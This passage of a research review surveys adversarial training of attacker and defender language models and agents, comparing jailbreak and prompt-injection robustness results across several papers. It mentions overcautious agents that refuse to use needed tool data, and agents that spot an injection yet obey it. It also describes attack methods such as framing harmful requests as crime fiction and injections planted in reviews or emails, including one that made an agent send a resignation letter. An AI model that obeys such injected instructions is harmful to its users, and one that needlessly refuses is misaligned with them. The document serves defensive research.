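Paulus and colleagues update both models in the same step, so each can respond to the other's current behavior. They argue that alternating between the models is inefficient and can be unstable. This argument is strongest against the traditional cycle, in which developers finish training an attacker before they start on the defender. It is weaker against swapping every ten steps, which is much closer to training both models at once.

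To see how much the interval matters, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a version of AdvGRPO that swaps after every step. They also removed separate normalization and attacker preparation, one at a time. They trained each version for 300 steps with three random seeds. Each cell gives the mean attack success rate (ASR) in percent, followed by the standard deviation across seeds.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
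|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGRPO | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 1.9 ± 0.6 |
| Swap every step | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 1.9 ± 0.5 |
| No separate normalization | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 | 2.1 ± 1.4 |
| No attacker preparation | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 | 3.1 ± 2.2 |

Swapping more often made little difference, except perhaps on DAN. Neither team compares alternating with fully simultaneous updates, so the dispute remains open.

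The full version has the lowest mean on almost every test, but three runs are too few to establish most of the differences. On WildJailbreak, removing attacker preparation raised the mean by 10.3 points, but the uncertainty in that version's mean is about 16.9 ÷ √3 = 9.8 points. The evidence is somewhat better on HarmBench, where the 2.2-point increase is about twice its uncertainty. Preparation and separate normalization may mainly prevent an occasional bad run, since the WildJailbreak results varied much more without them.

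All 12 runs were stable, and the defender's helpfulness stayed high throughout. This shows that GRPO can work for co-training, despite the erratic behavior that Paulus and colleagues saw in AdvGame's version. Training remained stable without each of the three components, so something else may explain the difference from AdvGame. AdvGRPO also trains small adapters instead of the whole model and uses a stronger judge, but the ablation doesn't vary either.

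### A larger attacker

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a more capable attacker produces a more robust defender. With a 14-billion-parameter attacker instead of a 7-billion-parameter one, the attack success rate against the trained defender was 4.7% instead of 8.1% on HarmBench, and 21.2% instead of 31.7% on WildJailbreak. The improvement on DAN was less than 2 points.

Some of the gain came from greater caution. The defender trained against the larger attacker answered 88.8% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts, down from 95.6% with the smaller attacker. Averaging this rate with the share of WildJailbreak attacks resisted gives 83.8% for the larger attacker and 82.0% for the smaller, a much narrower gap than the one in ASR. The pattern fits the shortcut described above, because compliance on XSTest's plain questions fell by only 2 points. Each figure comes from a single run,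 and the ablation shows that WildJailbreak ASR can vary by several points between seeds.

### How the attacks became alike

As training continued, the attacker used a narrower range of framings. To study this, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against GPT-4.1 for 200 steps and had it write eight attacks for each test request. Almost all the sampled attacks presented the request as material for a thriller or crime novel.

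GRPO encourages this by comparing each attack only with others in its group. Once all eight attacks use a novel, the comparison can favor one novel over another but can't show that a different approach would have worked.

The team tried two ways of making the attacker's choice of tokens less predictable, both based on the entropy of its next-token probabilities. The first adds a bonus when entropy falls too low in the first five tokens, where the attacker usually commits to an approach. The second, called OPEFO, estimates how each token in an update will change entropy, then reweights the tokens so that the increases and decreases cancel out.

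| Measure | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate (%) | 83.9 | 73.4 | 83.8 |
| Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Difference in meaning (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

An entropy of 1.02 corresponds to an even choice among e^1.02 = 2.8 tokens at each position, and 1.60 to a choice among 5.0. The bonus therefore made the attacker's wording noticeably more varied, but the attacks became only slightly more varied in meaning and worked less often. Some now used a documentary or a training course instead of a novel, but they still placed the request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. Raising the maximum bonus from 0.1 to 0.15 made the output incoherent. OPEFO had little to correct and changed almost nothing.

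Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that this narrow range of attacks may explain why about a quarter of DAN attacks still worked on their trained defenders. They don't test this, and the evidence from Self-RedTeam is mixed. Its attacks stayed more varied, yet two other teams that tested it found almost no improvement on DAN. The measurements above also come from an attacker facing a frozen opponent. Self-RedTeam's attacker lost variety under that condition too, so AdvGRPO's attacks may have been more varied during co-training.

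### Remedies beyond the choice of words

Since varying the tokens did not vary the strategy, Bullwinkel and colleagues propose rewarding new strategies directly. They also suggest giving the attacker several strategy instructions, training it against a pool of defenders, or adding outside jailbreaks to the defender's training. They haven't tested these ideas in AdvGRPO. Earlier work by Zheng and colleagues supports rewarding novelty, since a bonus for prompts unlike previous ones more than halved the attack success rate in one of their tests.

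Another approach is to keep a collection of attacks outside the attacker's weights. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, do this with personas, which are descriptions of a character that the model should play while answering. A language model alters and combines existing personas, and the program tests the results on the defender. It selects parents partly by the success of their descendants:

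estimated success = (own successes + discounted successes of descendants) ÷ (own attempts + discounted attempts of descendants)

Suppose a persona worked in 10 of 50 attempts and its only child worked in 40 of 50. If counts are halved with each generation, the parent's estimate is (10 + 20) ÷ (50 + 25) = 40%, twice its own success rate. The program can therefore return to a mediocre persona that has produced a strong one. It also gives a bonus to personas that it has seldom used as parents. Without this bonus, the search improved quickly and then stalled.

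The defender learns to prefer safe answers to harmful ones when a prompt contains a persona, and it trains on ordinary tasks to limit over-refusal. A KL penalty keeps its answers to a harmful request with a persona close to those it would give without the persona. The original model usually refuses the plain request, and the method relies on this.

Li and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with personas from a separate search. Average ASR on seven benchmarks fell from 60.1% to 5.4%, compared with 34.0% for Self-RedTeam. Without the KL penalty, average ASR was 9.9%, so most of the improvement came from the rest of the training. The defender also refused more harmless requests, 9.1% instead of 5.4%. DAN remained the hardest benchmark, with an ASR of 17.6%.

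These are strong results for one kind of attack. The personas were about as varied as those from an ordinary genetic search, but Li and colleagues don't check whether that variety made the defender safer. The experiment also doesn't show how to preserve variety in an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, because their attacker is a search program.

*Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (Raj and Deb, 2026) proposes evolving populations of attackers and defenders. Every attacker would face every defender and be scored on the combined results, so it would gain little by exploiting a weakness in just one defender. Each side would also have several goals. For example, an attacker would try to succeed while staying hard to detect, and the program would keep attackers that balance these two goals differently.

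The idea comes from research on simulated wargames, and Raj and Deb report no experiments with language models. The method could require a lot of compute. With 50 attackers and 50 defenders, a single request would require 2,500 exchanges per generation, and 100 requests would require 250,000. Raj and Deb suggest testing only a sample of opponents or predicting some of the results with a model that needs less compute. The method also might not produce different strategies, since attackers could differ in how they balance success and stealth while all using the same fictional setting.

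### Comparing the defenders

Bullwinkel and colleagues compare AdvGRPO with Self-RedTeam and AdvGame on Qwen2.5-7B. They take the other two systems' scores from the AdvGame paper, where GPT-4o was the judge, and measure the base model and their own defenders with each benchmark's recommended classifier. The table lists the two sets of measurements separately, each with its own scores for the base model. The first four columns of results give attack success rates (ASRs), and the last two give the percentage of harmless prompts answered.

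| Model | Judge | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Disguised harmless prompts | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-4o | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 38.6 | 100.0 | 82.4 |
| Self-RedTeam | GPT-4o | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 22.0 | 98.4 | 82.8 |
| AdvGame | GPT-4o | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 94.4 | 81.2 |
| Base model | Recommended classifiers | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 | 99.2 | 95.6 |
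| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | Recommended classifiers | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | Recommended classifiers | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 88.8 | 93.6 |

AdvGRPO appears to answer far more XSTest questions than AdvGame because the two were evaluated differently, though Bullwinkel and colleagues present the gap as an advantage. The base model scored 95.6% in the AdvGRPO measurements and 82.4% in the AdvGame measurements, and each trained system scored within 2 points of its own base score.

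The tie at 4.7% on HarmBench is also misleading, because AdvGame's rate is 15% of its base model's rate on the same test, while AdvGRPO's is 25%, even with the larger attacker. The AdvGame figure covers only ready-made jailbreaks, and the AdvGRPO paper doesn't specify whether its HarmBench test used those or plain requests. On WildJailbreak, AdvGame's rate is 12% of its base model's, AdvGRPO's is 25% and Self-RedTeam's is 59%.

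AdvGame therefore seems to have the most resistant defender of the three, but dividing by the base rate is only a rough correction. WildJailbreak was also a less familiar test for AdvGRPO, which took its harmful seeds from AdvBench, while Self-RedTeam and AdvGame took theirs from WildJailbreak.

AdvGRPO preserved knowledge and reasoning well, and its score on the instruction-following test IFBench did not change with the larger attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test open-ended conversation, which got worse when Self-RedTeam trained without supervised examples.

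### Three sets of scores for Self-RedTeam

Self-RedTeam's results show how much the evaluation can affect a ranking. Three teams have tested its version of Qwen2.5-7B. Wen and colleagues judged the answers with Qwen3Guard, and Paulus and colleagues used GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues used WildGuard for HarmBench and WildJailbreak, but say they scored DAN and XSTest against those benchmarks' own labels. Each table cell gives the percentage for the base model, then for Self-RedTeam.

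| Test | Self-RedTeam paper | MAGIC paper | AdvGame paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, fixed attacks | 27.8 → 16.1 | 36.3 → 23.7 | 31.6 → 16.8 |
| WildJailbreak attacks | 86.4 → 48.9 | 70.1 → 44.2 | 69.6 → 41.1 |
| DAN attacks | 39.0 → 22.2 | 32.7 → 32.3 | 36.3 → 36.3 |
| XSTest harmless prompts answered | 94.8 → 96.0 | 94.0 → 90.4 | 82.4 → 82.8 |

The base model is the same in all three columns, so differences in its scores must come from the evaluation, including the judge, its instructions and the way the model generates answers. These differences reach 17 points on WildJailbreak, more than the improvement AdvGRPO got from a larger attacker. A strict judge can make every defender look less safe without changing their ranking, but the ranking can change if judges disagree more about one defender's typical answers than another's.

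The DAN results are harder to explain. All three teams got broadly similar scores for the base model, but only Liu and colleagues found a substantial improvement after training. The improvement did not depend on using WildGuard as the training judge, because the version they trained with Qwen3Guard did equally well, at 21.1%. The difference between teams may come from the scoring, since the other two had a model judge the answers, while Liu and colleagues say they relied on DAN's own labels.

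The models may also differ. The other two teams tested a checkpoint (a saved copy of the trained model) that Liu and colleagues had released, while the published scores for the 7-billion-parameter model are averages over three runs. The released checkpoint could be worse than average or come from a different stage of the work. Scoring its DAN answers with Liu and colleagues' method would help separate the two explanations. A result near 22% would suggest that the scoring caused the difference, and one above 30% would suggest that the checkpoint did.

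How Self-RedTeam compares with AdvGRPO on DAN depends on which scores are used. Self-RedTeam is more than 10 points worse with the GPT-4o scores that Bullwinkel and colleagues use, but slightly better than both AdvGRPO defenders with the scores from its own paper. The second comparison may well be fairer for this benchmark, because the two papers' base scores differ by only 0.3 points.

### Attackers that work on other models

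Co-training also produces an attacker that may be useful against models it never faced. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained theirs only against GPT-4.1, then tested it on three small open models. In conversation, the 14-billion-parameter attacker succeeded with 82.0% of HarmBench requests against Phi-4-mini, 86.0% against Gemma 2 9B and 88.5% against Llama 3.1 8B. With single messages, it succeeded less often, between 61.0% and 68.5% of the time. These are all older models, so the results don't show how well the attacks would work on current commercial ones.

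Such an attacker can help developers find weaknesses, but anyone who obtains a copy can use it against other people's models. The attacker writes new prompts for each request, so blocking a published list of its attacks would offer little protection. Paulus and colleagues recommend keeping attackers, their prompts and their training records in controlled settings for authorized testing. Raj and Deb also want developers to restrict access to evolved attackers, and to report how robust the defenders are instead of publishing attack prompts.

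This is easier with separate models, because developers can publish the defender and keep the attacker private. Self-RedTeam's two roles share the same weights, so releasing the defender also releases the attacker. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that its attacks could be misused against less secure models, but argue that the benefits of safer models outweigh this risk.

Withholding an attacker offers only limited protection once the method is public. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single machine with four A100 processors, and attacker-only training took 200 steps. The untrained 14-billion-parameter model, which anyone can download, succeeded with 60.0% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4.1 when it had the right instructions and several turns. Someone with the trained attacker would start at 91.0% without doing the training.

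## CoER and other training against instructions hidden in tool results

Most of the defenders described so far answer a user who may be hostile, and refusing is often the right response. Under indirect prompt injection, the user is honest and still needs the task done. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a desk lamp from an online shop. Someone has written in a product review that the order can't go through until the agent sends a one-time passcode to an outside address. The agent can't skip the page, because it has the price and the order button, and refusing would leave the user without a lamp. The agent has to use the data on the page and ignore the instruction in the review.

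Success is easier to judge here than in a chat. A program can check the tool calls or the final state of the shop to see whether the order went through and whether the agent sent the passcode. This avoids many of the errors that judge models make, although a program only catches the harms its writers anticipated.

The attacker can write only in certain places, such as the review, and can't change the user's request. *GPT-Red* sets the same limit when training an attacker for OpenAI's agents. *Learning to Inject* (2026) points out that an injection must also produce a specific tool call with the right parameters, so making the agent more compliant in general isn't enough.

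An agent may buy the lamp and leak the passcode in the same run, so high task completion doesn't show that it is safe. *CoER* therefore also reports safe completion, the share of runs in which the agent finishes the task and the attack fails.

### What each outcome earns

The table shows the rewards for the four outcomes in the lamp example under three systems. CoER trains the attacker and the agent together, and so does ARLAS, which Wang, Li and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (2025). RETA, which He, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), trains the attacker and then the agent.

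| Lamp bought? | Passcode sent? | CoER agent | CoER attacker | ARLAS agent | ARLAS attacker | RETA agent (security, task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | +1 | +0.05 | +1 | −1 | 1, 1 |
| No | No | −0.2 | +0.05 | −1 | −1 | 1, 0 |
| Yes | Yes | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0, 1 |
| No | Yes | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0, 0 |

(The 0.05 is a small reward for correctly formatted injections. ARLAS ends a run at the first leak, so it doesn't distinguish the last two outcomes.)

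In CoER, buying the lamp doesn't make up for leaking the passcode. Giving up costs much less than a leak, which might tempt a cautious agent to stop whenever a page looks suspicious. Suppose that an agent that carries on buys the lamp safely with probability s, leaks the passcode with probability h, and otherwise fails harmlessly. Its average reward is

s − h − 0.2 × (1 − s − h) = 1.2s − 0.8h − 0.2

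Giving up earns −0.2, so carrying on earns more whenever s is more than two-thirds of h. With s = 50% and h = 40%, carrying on earns 0.08 on average. The rule discourages needless refusals, but here it also encourages the agent to take a 40% risk of a leak, which few users would accept.

ARLAS gives its agent −1 whether it leaks or fails harmlessly, so leaking carries no extra penalty on a task the agent can't finish. If every run in a GRPO group fails, some with leaks and some without, they all get the same reward and the agent doesn't learn to avoid the leaks. Both sides get −1 when the task fails without a leak, so the game isn't zero-sum, although Wang and colleagues describe it that way.

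RETA scores security and task completion separately and normalizes each score before combining them, as AdvGRPO does. If the two raw scores count equally, an agent that gives up without leaking the passcode gets the same raw total as one that buys the lamp but leaks the passcode.

### CoER's three stages

In CoER, the attacker and the agent both start from Qwen3.5-9B. They train on 12,705 simulated tasks in seven areas, including banking, travel, shopping and office work. A quarter of the tasks contain no injection.

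Like MAGIC, CoER begins with a supervised warm-up for the attacker. Two larger models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Seed2.0, attack the untrained agent, and a program keeps the 3,995 runs in which they succeed. These runs average about three injections, and later injections can respond to what the agent has just done. The attacker learns to imitate every injection, including early ones that failed, so its training includes examples of revising an injection that didn't work.

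This feedback makes the attacker more effective. In CoER, hiding the agent's actions and all earlier attempts from a trained attacker lowered its success rate against the untrained agent from 38.8% to 29.6%.

In the second stage, PPO trains both models, each with its own critic. Some runs pair the two current models, and both learn. Other runs pair one current model with an earlier version of its opponent, and only the current model learns. Some attacks on the agent also come from fixed templates.

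The final stage returns to supervised training. Attackers saved from co-training attack two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, as they carry out the training tasks. A program keeps the runs in which the stronger model finishes the task and resists the attack, but discards clumsy ones, such as those with tool errors. The agent then learns to imitate 5,760 demonstrations, including 853 that never reached an injection. Imitation lets the agent learn from every step of a safe run, rather than only from a reward based on how the run ended.

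### Why past opponents stay in training

Training against past opponents helps prevent the cycling and forgetting that can affect self-play. For example, an agent learning to resist fake error messages may forget how to handle fake system notices, and the attacker can then switch back to those. If the agent also faces old attackers, forgetting an old defense lowers its reward right away.

ARLAS keeps every saved attacker and picks one at random for each of the agent's runs. The attacker trains only against the newest agent, so it gets no reward for tricks that work only on outdated ones. One drawback is that the newest attacker appears in a shrinking share of the agent's runs, only a tenth once there are ten attackers.

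CoER keeps the proportions constant instead. When the agent learns from a run with an attack, the attack comes from the current attacker 53% of the time, a past attacker 33% and a fixed template 13%. The attacker also trains against past agents, which expose it to different ways of using tools.

At most four past versions of each model are in use at once, and CoER favors those with high recent rewards:

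selection weight = average reward − lowest average reward + 0.01

Three past attackers that succeed in 30%, 40% and 50% of their runs would have weights of 0.01, 0.11 and 0.21. The first would have only a 3% chance of filling the next free place. This weighting keeps the opposition strong, but an attack that the agent has learned to resist earns low rewards and tends to drop out, and the agent may then forget how to resist it. Safety Self-Play reduces this risk by giving extra priority to cases that are seldom replayed.

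The next table shows the effect of using past opponents, measured before the final stage. The last column gives the trained attacker's success rate against the untrained agent, counting only runs that reached an injection.

| Past opponents | ASR (%) | Safe completion (%) | Attacker's success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.48 | 51.73 | 57.40 |
| Past attackers only | 27.97 | 52.15 | 58.20 |
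| Past agents only | 27.55 | 52.65 | 63.10 |
| Both | 26.37 | 54.09 | 65.65 |

Adding past attackers alone stopped only six more attacks in 1,187 cases, which is weak evidence that they prevent forgetting. Adding past agents had a clearer effect because it produced a stronger attacker. The team trained each version only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### CoER's results

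The main test has 157 tasks without attacks, 168 attacks from fixed templates and 1,187 adaptive attacks. An attacker saved from co-training writes the adaptive attacks. Its weights stay the same for every agent, but it revises its injections within each run. All results are percentages.

| Agent | Tasks done, no attack | ASR, fixed attacks | ASR, adaptive attacks | Safe completion, adaptive attacks |
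|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 77.9 | 13.1 | 41.3 | 39.6 |
| Trained with PPO on fixed templates | 75.6 | 5.0 | 31.0 | 46.7 |
| Co-trained, no past opponents | 80.0 | 4.6 | 28.1 | 52.9 |
| Co-trained, past opponents | 79.2 | 4.4 | 25.8 | 54.8 |
| Full CoER | 80.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 76.2 |

Co-training beats reinforcement learning that uses fixed templates, but a quarter of adaptive attacks still succeed. Demonstrations from stronger models account for most of the remaining improvement. To test whether they work without co-training, the team fine-tuned both untrained and co-trained agents on two sets of demonstrations. The stronger models produced one set while facing fixed attacks and the other while facing the co-trained attackers. Each cell gives the adaptive ASR, then safe completion.

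| Starting agent | Demonstrations under fixed attacks | Demonstrations under co-trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.0 / 59.0 | 6.0 / 67.0 |
| Co-trained | 9.0 / 65.0 | 0.25 / 75.4 |

Imitating stronger models without co-training lowered ASR to 15.0%, compared with 25.8% for co-training alone. Only combining the two brought ASR close to zero. Co-training helped by giving the agent a better starting point and by producing attacks that led to more useful demonstrations.

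CoER also depends on good teacher models. GLM-5.2, which supplied four-fifths of the demonstrations, followed only 0.4% of the adaptive injections itself. Much of the final stage may therefore teach a small model what a larger one can already do. A developer protecting its strongest model would have no such teacher, and the experiments don't show how well CoER would work in that case.

The near-zero ASR may not hold for unfamiliar attackers, because the test attacker came from the same training run as the attackers behind the demonstrations. On AgentLAB, GPT-5.4 writes the injections and can revise a failed one once. Co-training cut ASR from 37.4% to 15.8% (150 of 949 attacks), but the demonstrations lowered it only to 14.1% (134 attacks). The demonstrations helped more against fixed attacks, cutting ASR from 17.1% to 2.5% on the AgentDyn benchmark and from 17.4% to 2.0% on the harder version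 of InjecAgent.

When four saved attackers each tried every case twice, at least one of the eight attempts succeeded in 5.0% of cases, compared with 0.25% for a single attempt.

The team let an attacker continue learning against the finished agent. Its success rate started at 0.36% and peaked at 0.59%. But this attacker came from co-training, so it began with strategies the agent had already learned to resist. It also had few successes to learn from, because at a success rate of 0.36%, a batch of 128 runs contains no success 63% of the time. A new attacker with a different warm-up would be a stricter test. In *Learning to Inject*, a trained attacker reached a success rate of 21.9% against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model hardened against prompt injection, while attack templates failed completely.

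In a separate test without attacks, the agent completed as many tasks overall after CoER training as the untrained one. But it completed 11 of 16 banking tasks, down from 15, while its shopping score rose from 7 to 12 out of 20.

The CoER team also tested MAGIC's 7-billion-parameter defender, which completed only 25.5% of the tasks when there were no attacks. Its safety training may have contributed to the low score, but it also started from an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose own score the team doesn't report.

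### ARLAS: large gains at home, small gains elsewhere

ARLAS trains in BrowserGym, a simulated environment for web agents. At each step, the attacker adds text to the page, and it wins if the agent reveals any of the invented personal data in its instructions. A program detects leaks by searching the agent's tool calls for that data. An encoded password would escape this check, so the attacker gets no reward for making the agent send one.

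On new BrowserGym tasks, later agents resisted each attacker better, and later attackers succeeded more often against each agent. ASR between agents and attackers from the same stage rose over training, so the attacker was improving faster. The final ARLAS agent was also safer than agents trained with other methods, whichever method's attacker it faced.

The gains were much smaller on AgentDojo, a different set of simulated tool tasks. ASR fell from 6.3% to 5.4% for Gemma 3 12B and from 1.6% to 1.4% for Qwen3 14B, while task completion rose by about one point for each. The low starting rates left little room to improve. Training without past attackers left Gemma's ASR at 6.6%, slightly worse than before training, which supports keeping them. But SPAG, an older self-play method, also reached 5.4%.

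Wang and colleagues report that the attacks became more varied during training, but they measured variety across all the saved attackers' attacks combined. This measure can rise even if each attacker repeats a single trick, as long as the tricks differ from one attacker to another. Wang and colleagues also didn't train a new attacker against the finished agent.

### RETA: the attacker first, then the agent

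RETA's attacker trains against a frozen, untrained agent, and a program saves every injection that works. The agent then trains on this archive. The attacker never adapts to the agent's new defenses, so RETA relies on a wide variety of attacks.

AdvGRPO's attacker kept disguising requests as fiction even when its wording varied. To reward new strategies instead of new wording, RETA has a language model describe how each injection works, for example by pretending that the user's task is already finished. The program maintains a dictionary of known strategies, and a judge rates how well the dictionary explains the new injection, from 1 to 5. The attacker's bonus is

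bonus = 1 − (rating − 1) ÷ 4

A fully familiar strategy is rated 5 and gets no bonus, while one rated 2 gets a bonus of 0.75. Every 50 steps, the program adds successful injections rated 1 or 2 to the dictionary, so repeating them brings a smaller bonus.

A pilot experiment gives this bonus modest support. For each 50-step phase, He and colleagues trained a new agent on that phase's attacks and tested it on an unfamiliar attack. Between the first and last phases, ASR fell from 50% to 20% with the bonus and rose from 20% to 25% without it. But the two series started 30 points apart and ended only 5 points apart.

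During its own training, the agent reasons before each tool call. It has to identify anything in the latest tool result that is meant to redirect it, and explain why the planned call follows from the user's request. A judge model scores this reasoning, and programs check whether the agent resisted the attack and finished the task.

Of the systems here, only RETA had its finished agent tested against newly trained attackers. The tests used six attacks that adapt to each agent, three of them by training an attacker with reinforcement learning. He and colleagues tested each model on 40 cases per attack, or 240 in total. The table converts their percentages into counts and includes Meta SecAlign, an existing training method that teaches a model to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions.

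| Model | Training | Successful attacks (of 240) | User tasks completed (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 77 | 138 |
| Qwen3-4B | Meta SecAlign | 30 | 166 |
| Qwen3-4B | RETA | 7 | 134 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 34 | 113 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 12 | 115 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RETA | 9 | 118 |

On Qwen, RETA stopped 23 more attacks than Meta SecAlign but completed 32 fewer tasks. Which agent is better depends on how harmful a successful attack would be. On Llama, RETA stopped three more attacks and completed three more tasks.

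He and colleagues read through the failures and found two patterns. Sometimes the agent identified an injection but followed it anyway, which is possible because the outcome rewards don't check whether each action matches the reasoning before it. Other times, the agent refused to use any information from a tool result, even when the user's task required it.

In a follow-up, *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that rewarding only the outcome can teach an agent to give up whenever something looks suspicious. Their system therefore also gives feedback on individual tokens. Across three models, between 0% and 10% of adaptive attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, and the trained agents completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as the untrained ones.

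PIPETTE also reports an exception to Bullwinkel and colleagues' conclusion that a more capable attacker produces a more robust defender. Of two existing attackers, PISmith succeeded in 68.8% of its attempts during training and RL-Hammer in 33.4%. Yet the agent trained on PISmith's attacks had an ASR of 47.5% against the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks, compared with 27.5% for the agent trained on RL-Hammer's. He and colleagues attribute this partly to both attackers repeating similar strategies, so the agent learns little from additional successful attacks. If this test also used 40 cases, the difference is only eight cases.

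### AdvSim2Real: training in a simulated web

The other systems adapt the attacks but not the tasks, so an agent learns little from tasks it has already mastered. Adding new tasks usually means building new websites. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a world model, a language model that predicts the page that follows each of the agent's actions. It can simulate a page for any task, with or without an injection.

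First, a third model learns to write tasks of suitable difficulty while the agent practices them. If the agent solves a task with probability p, the task writer earns

reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

minus a penalty for repetition. A task that the agent solves half the time earns 1, one it solves three-quarters of the time earns 0.5, and one it always solves earns 0. These rewards favor the tasks from which GRPO-style training learns most.

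In the second stage, the attacker and the agent take turns learning. The attacker is rewarded only for turning a success into a failure. Suppose that, without an attack, the agent completes a task in three out of four runs. The program replays the three successful runs with the same injection, and two now fail. The attacker's reward is 2/3, because the run that failed without an attack doesn't count. But an injection may succeed only because the world model removes a button that the task needs, and the attacker is still rewarded.

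The trained agent has 4 billion parameters, and the test contains 150 form-filling tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks that a judge model rated as complete.

| Agent | No attack | Attackers from training | Kimi-K3 as attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.9 | 48.1 | 23.0 |
| After task training | 79.3 | 54.3 | not tested |
| After attack training | 81.3 | 57.5 | 30.7 |

Two-thirds of the improvement against the attackers used in training came before the agent had seen any injections. But an agent that skipped task training did almost as well against these attackers, at 57.0%, so either kind of training can produce much of the gain.

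Kimi-K3 is a large commercial model that took no part in the training. It chooses its injection after seeing the current page, but it doesn't learn from attacking the trained agent. Its attacks lowered the untrained agent's completion rate by 51.9 points and the trained agent's by 50.6. Measured in points, most of the trained agent's gain under these attacks therefore matches its gain without attacks. Hashmi and colleagues say future tests should include an attacker that adapts to the trained agent.

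They also ran the agents from the task-training stage in a real Chromium browser, where a program checked the submitted forms. The success rate rose from 25.6% before training to 44.4% after it, so the agent had learned more than how to exploit the simulation. But the simulated scores were unreliable. About 69% of the untrained agent's apparent successes in the world model failed in the browser, as did 46% of the trained agent's, partly because the world model accepted badly formed actions that the browser rejected.

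The browser test used the benchmark's own pages, not live websites, and contained no injections. Hashmi and colleagues didn't run the agents from the attack-training stage in the browser, so the gains in robustness have been shown only in simulation. CoER, ARLAS and RETA were also tested only in simulated environments. Adding injections to AdvSim2Real's existing browser pages would be a fairly easy first step beyond simulation, because the program that checks the forms already detects changes to protected fields and clicks on forbidden buttons.

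## How AI companies use trained attackers on their own products

A company that releases an agent has to defend it against people who keep inventing new attacks. The company could co-train the product's model with an attacker, or harden the model in rounds by training each new version on attacks that worked against earlier ones. The published accounts from OpenAI and Google mostly describe hardening in rounds. OpenAI also uses co-training, but mainly to build the attacker.

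### OpenAI's attacker for a browser agent

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type inside the user's accounts. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the following loop.

1. The attacker, a large language model, looks for an injection that would make the agent do something harmful, such as sending an email or making a bank transfer.
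2. While it is still reasoning, it sends a draft to a simulator. The simulator runs the agent on the draft and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker revises the draft and tries again, several times if necessary, before submitting a final version. Reinforcement learning trains it on its successes and failures.
4. OpenAI trains an updated agent against its best attacker, giving priority to attacks that still work.
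5. Staff use records of the attacks to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's context and other safeguards. They can also imitate attacks seen in real use and feed them into the loop.

OpenAI's own attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it has access to the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show users. In one attack it found, an email planted in the user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter instead.

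After finding this class of attacks, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent and released it to all Atlas users. The post gives no ASR before or after the update. A spokesperson declined to say whether successful injections had measurably fallen, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*. The post also doesn't say how long a cycle takes or whether the attacker resumes learning against the updated agent, which would make the process a slow form of co-training rather than a series of patches.

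### Co-training the attacker, then hardening the product

OpenAI published much more about its next attacker in July 2026. The *GPT-Red* paper describes self-play between the attacker and a varied group of defenders. The attacker starts from GPT-5.5 and can change one tool result or a few unprivileged files. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text at the injection point. It can also query the defender a limited number of times, and sometimes sees the resulting actions and token probabilities.

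Only the final attack counts toward the attacker's reward. Programs and language models check that it stays within the limits, and an invalid attack gets no reward. For injections, the defender's reward depends on ignoring the attack and finishing the task.

Training against a group of defenders helps keep the attacks varied. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When several defenders are robust in different ways, the attacker has to look for each one's weakness. Attacks found against one of nine frozen defenders often failed against the others. OpenAI also tested saved attackers against defenders from different points in training, and later attackers were almost always better at breaking every defender. In MAGIC, by contrast, the attacker eventually became worse than an untrained one.

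GPT-5.6, the model OpenAI wanted to protect, did not take part in this game. OpenAI first finished training the attacker, then added a set of its injections to GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. The product's model therefore adapted to the attacker, but the attacker didn't adapt to it. RETA trains its agents in the same order. (The paper says that the defenders in the game learn at the same time as the attacker, but also that the final run used past models up to GPT-5.5. It doesn't specify which of them kept learning.)

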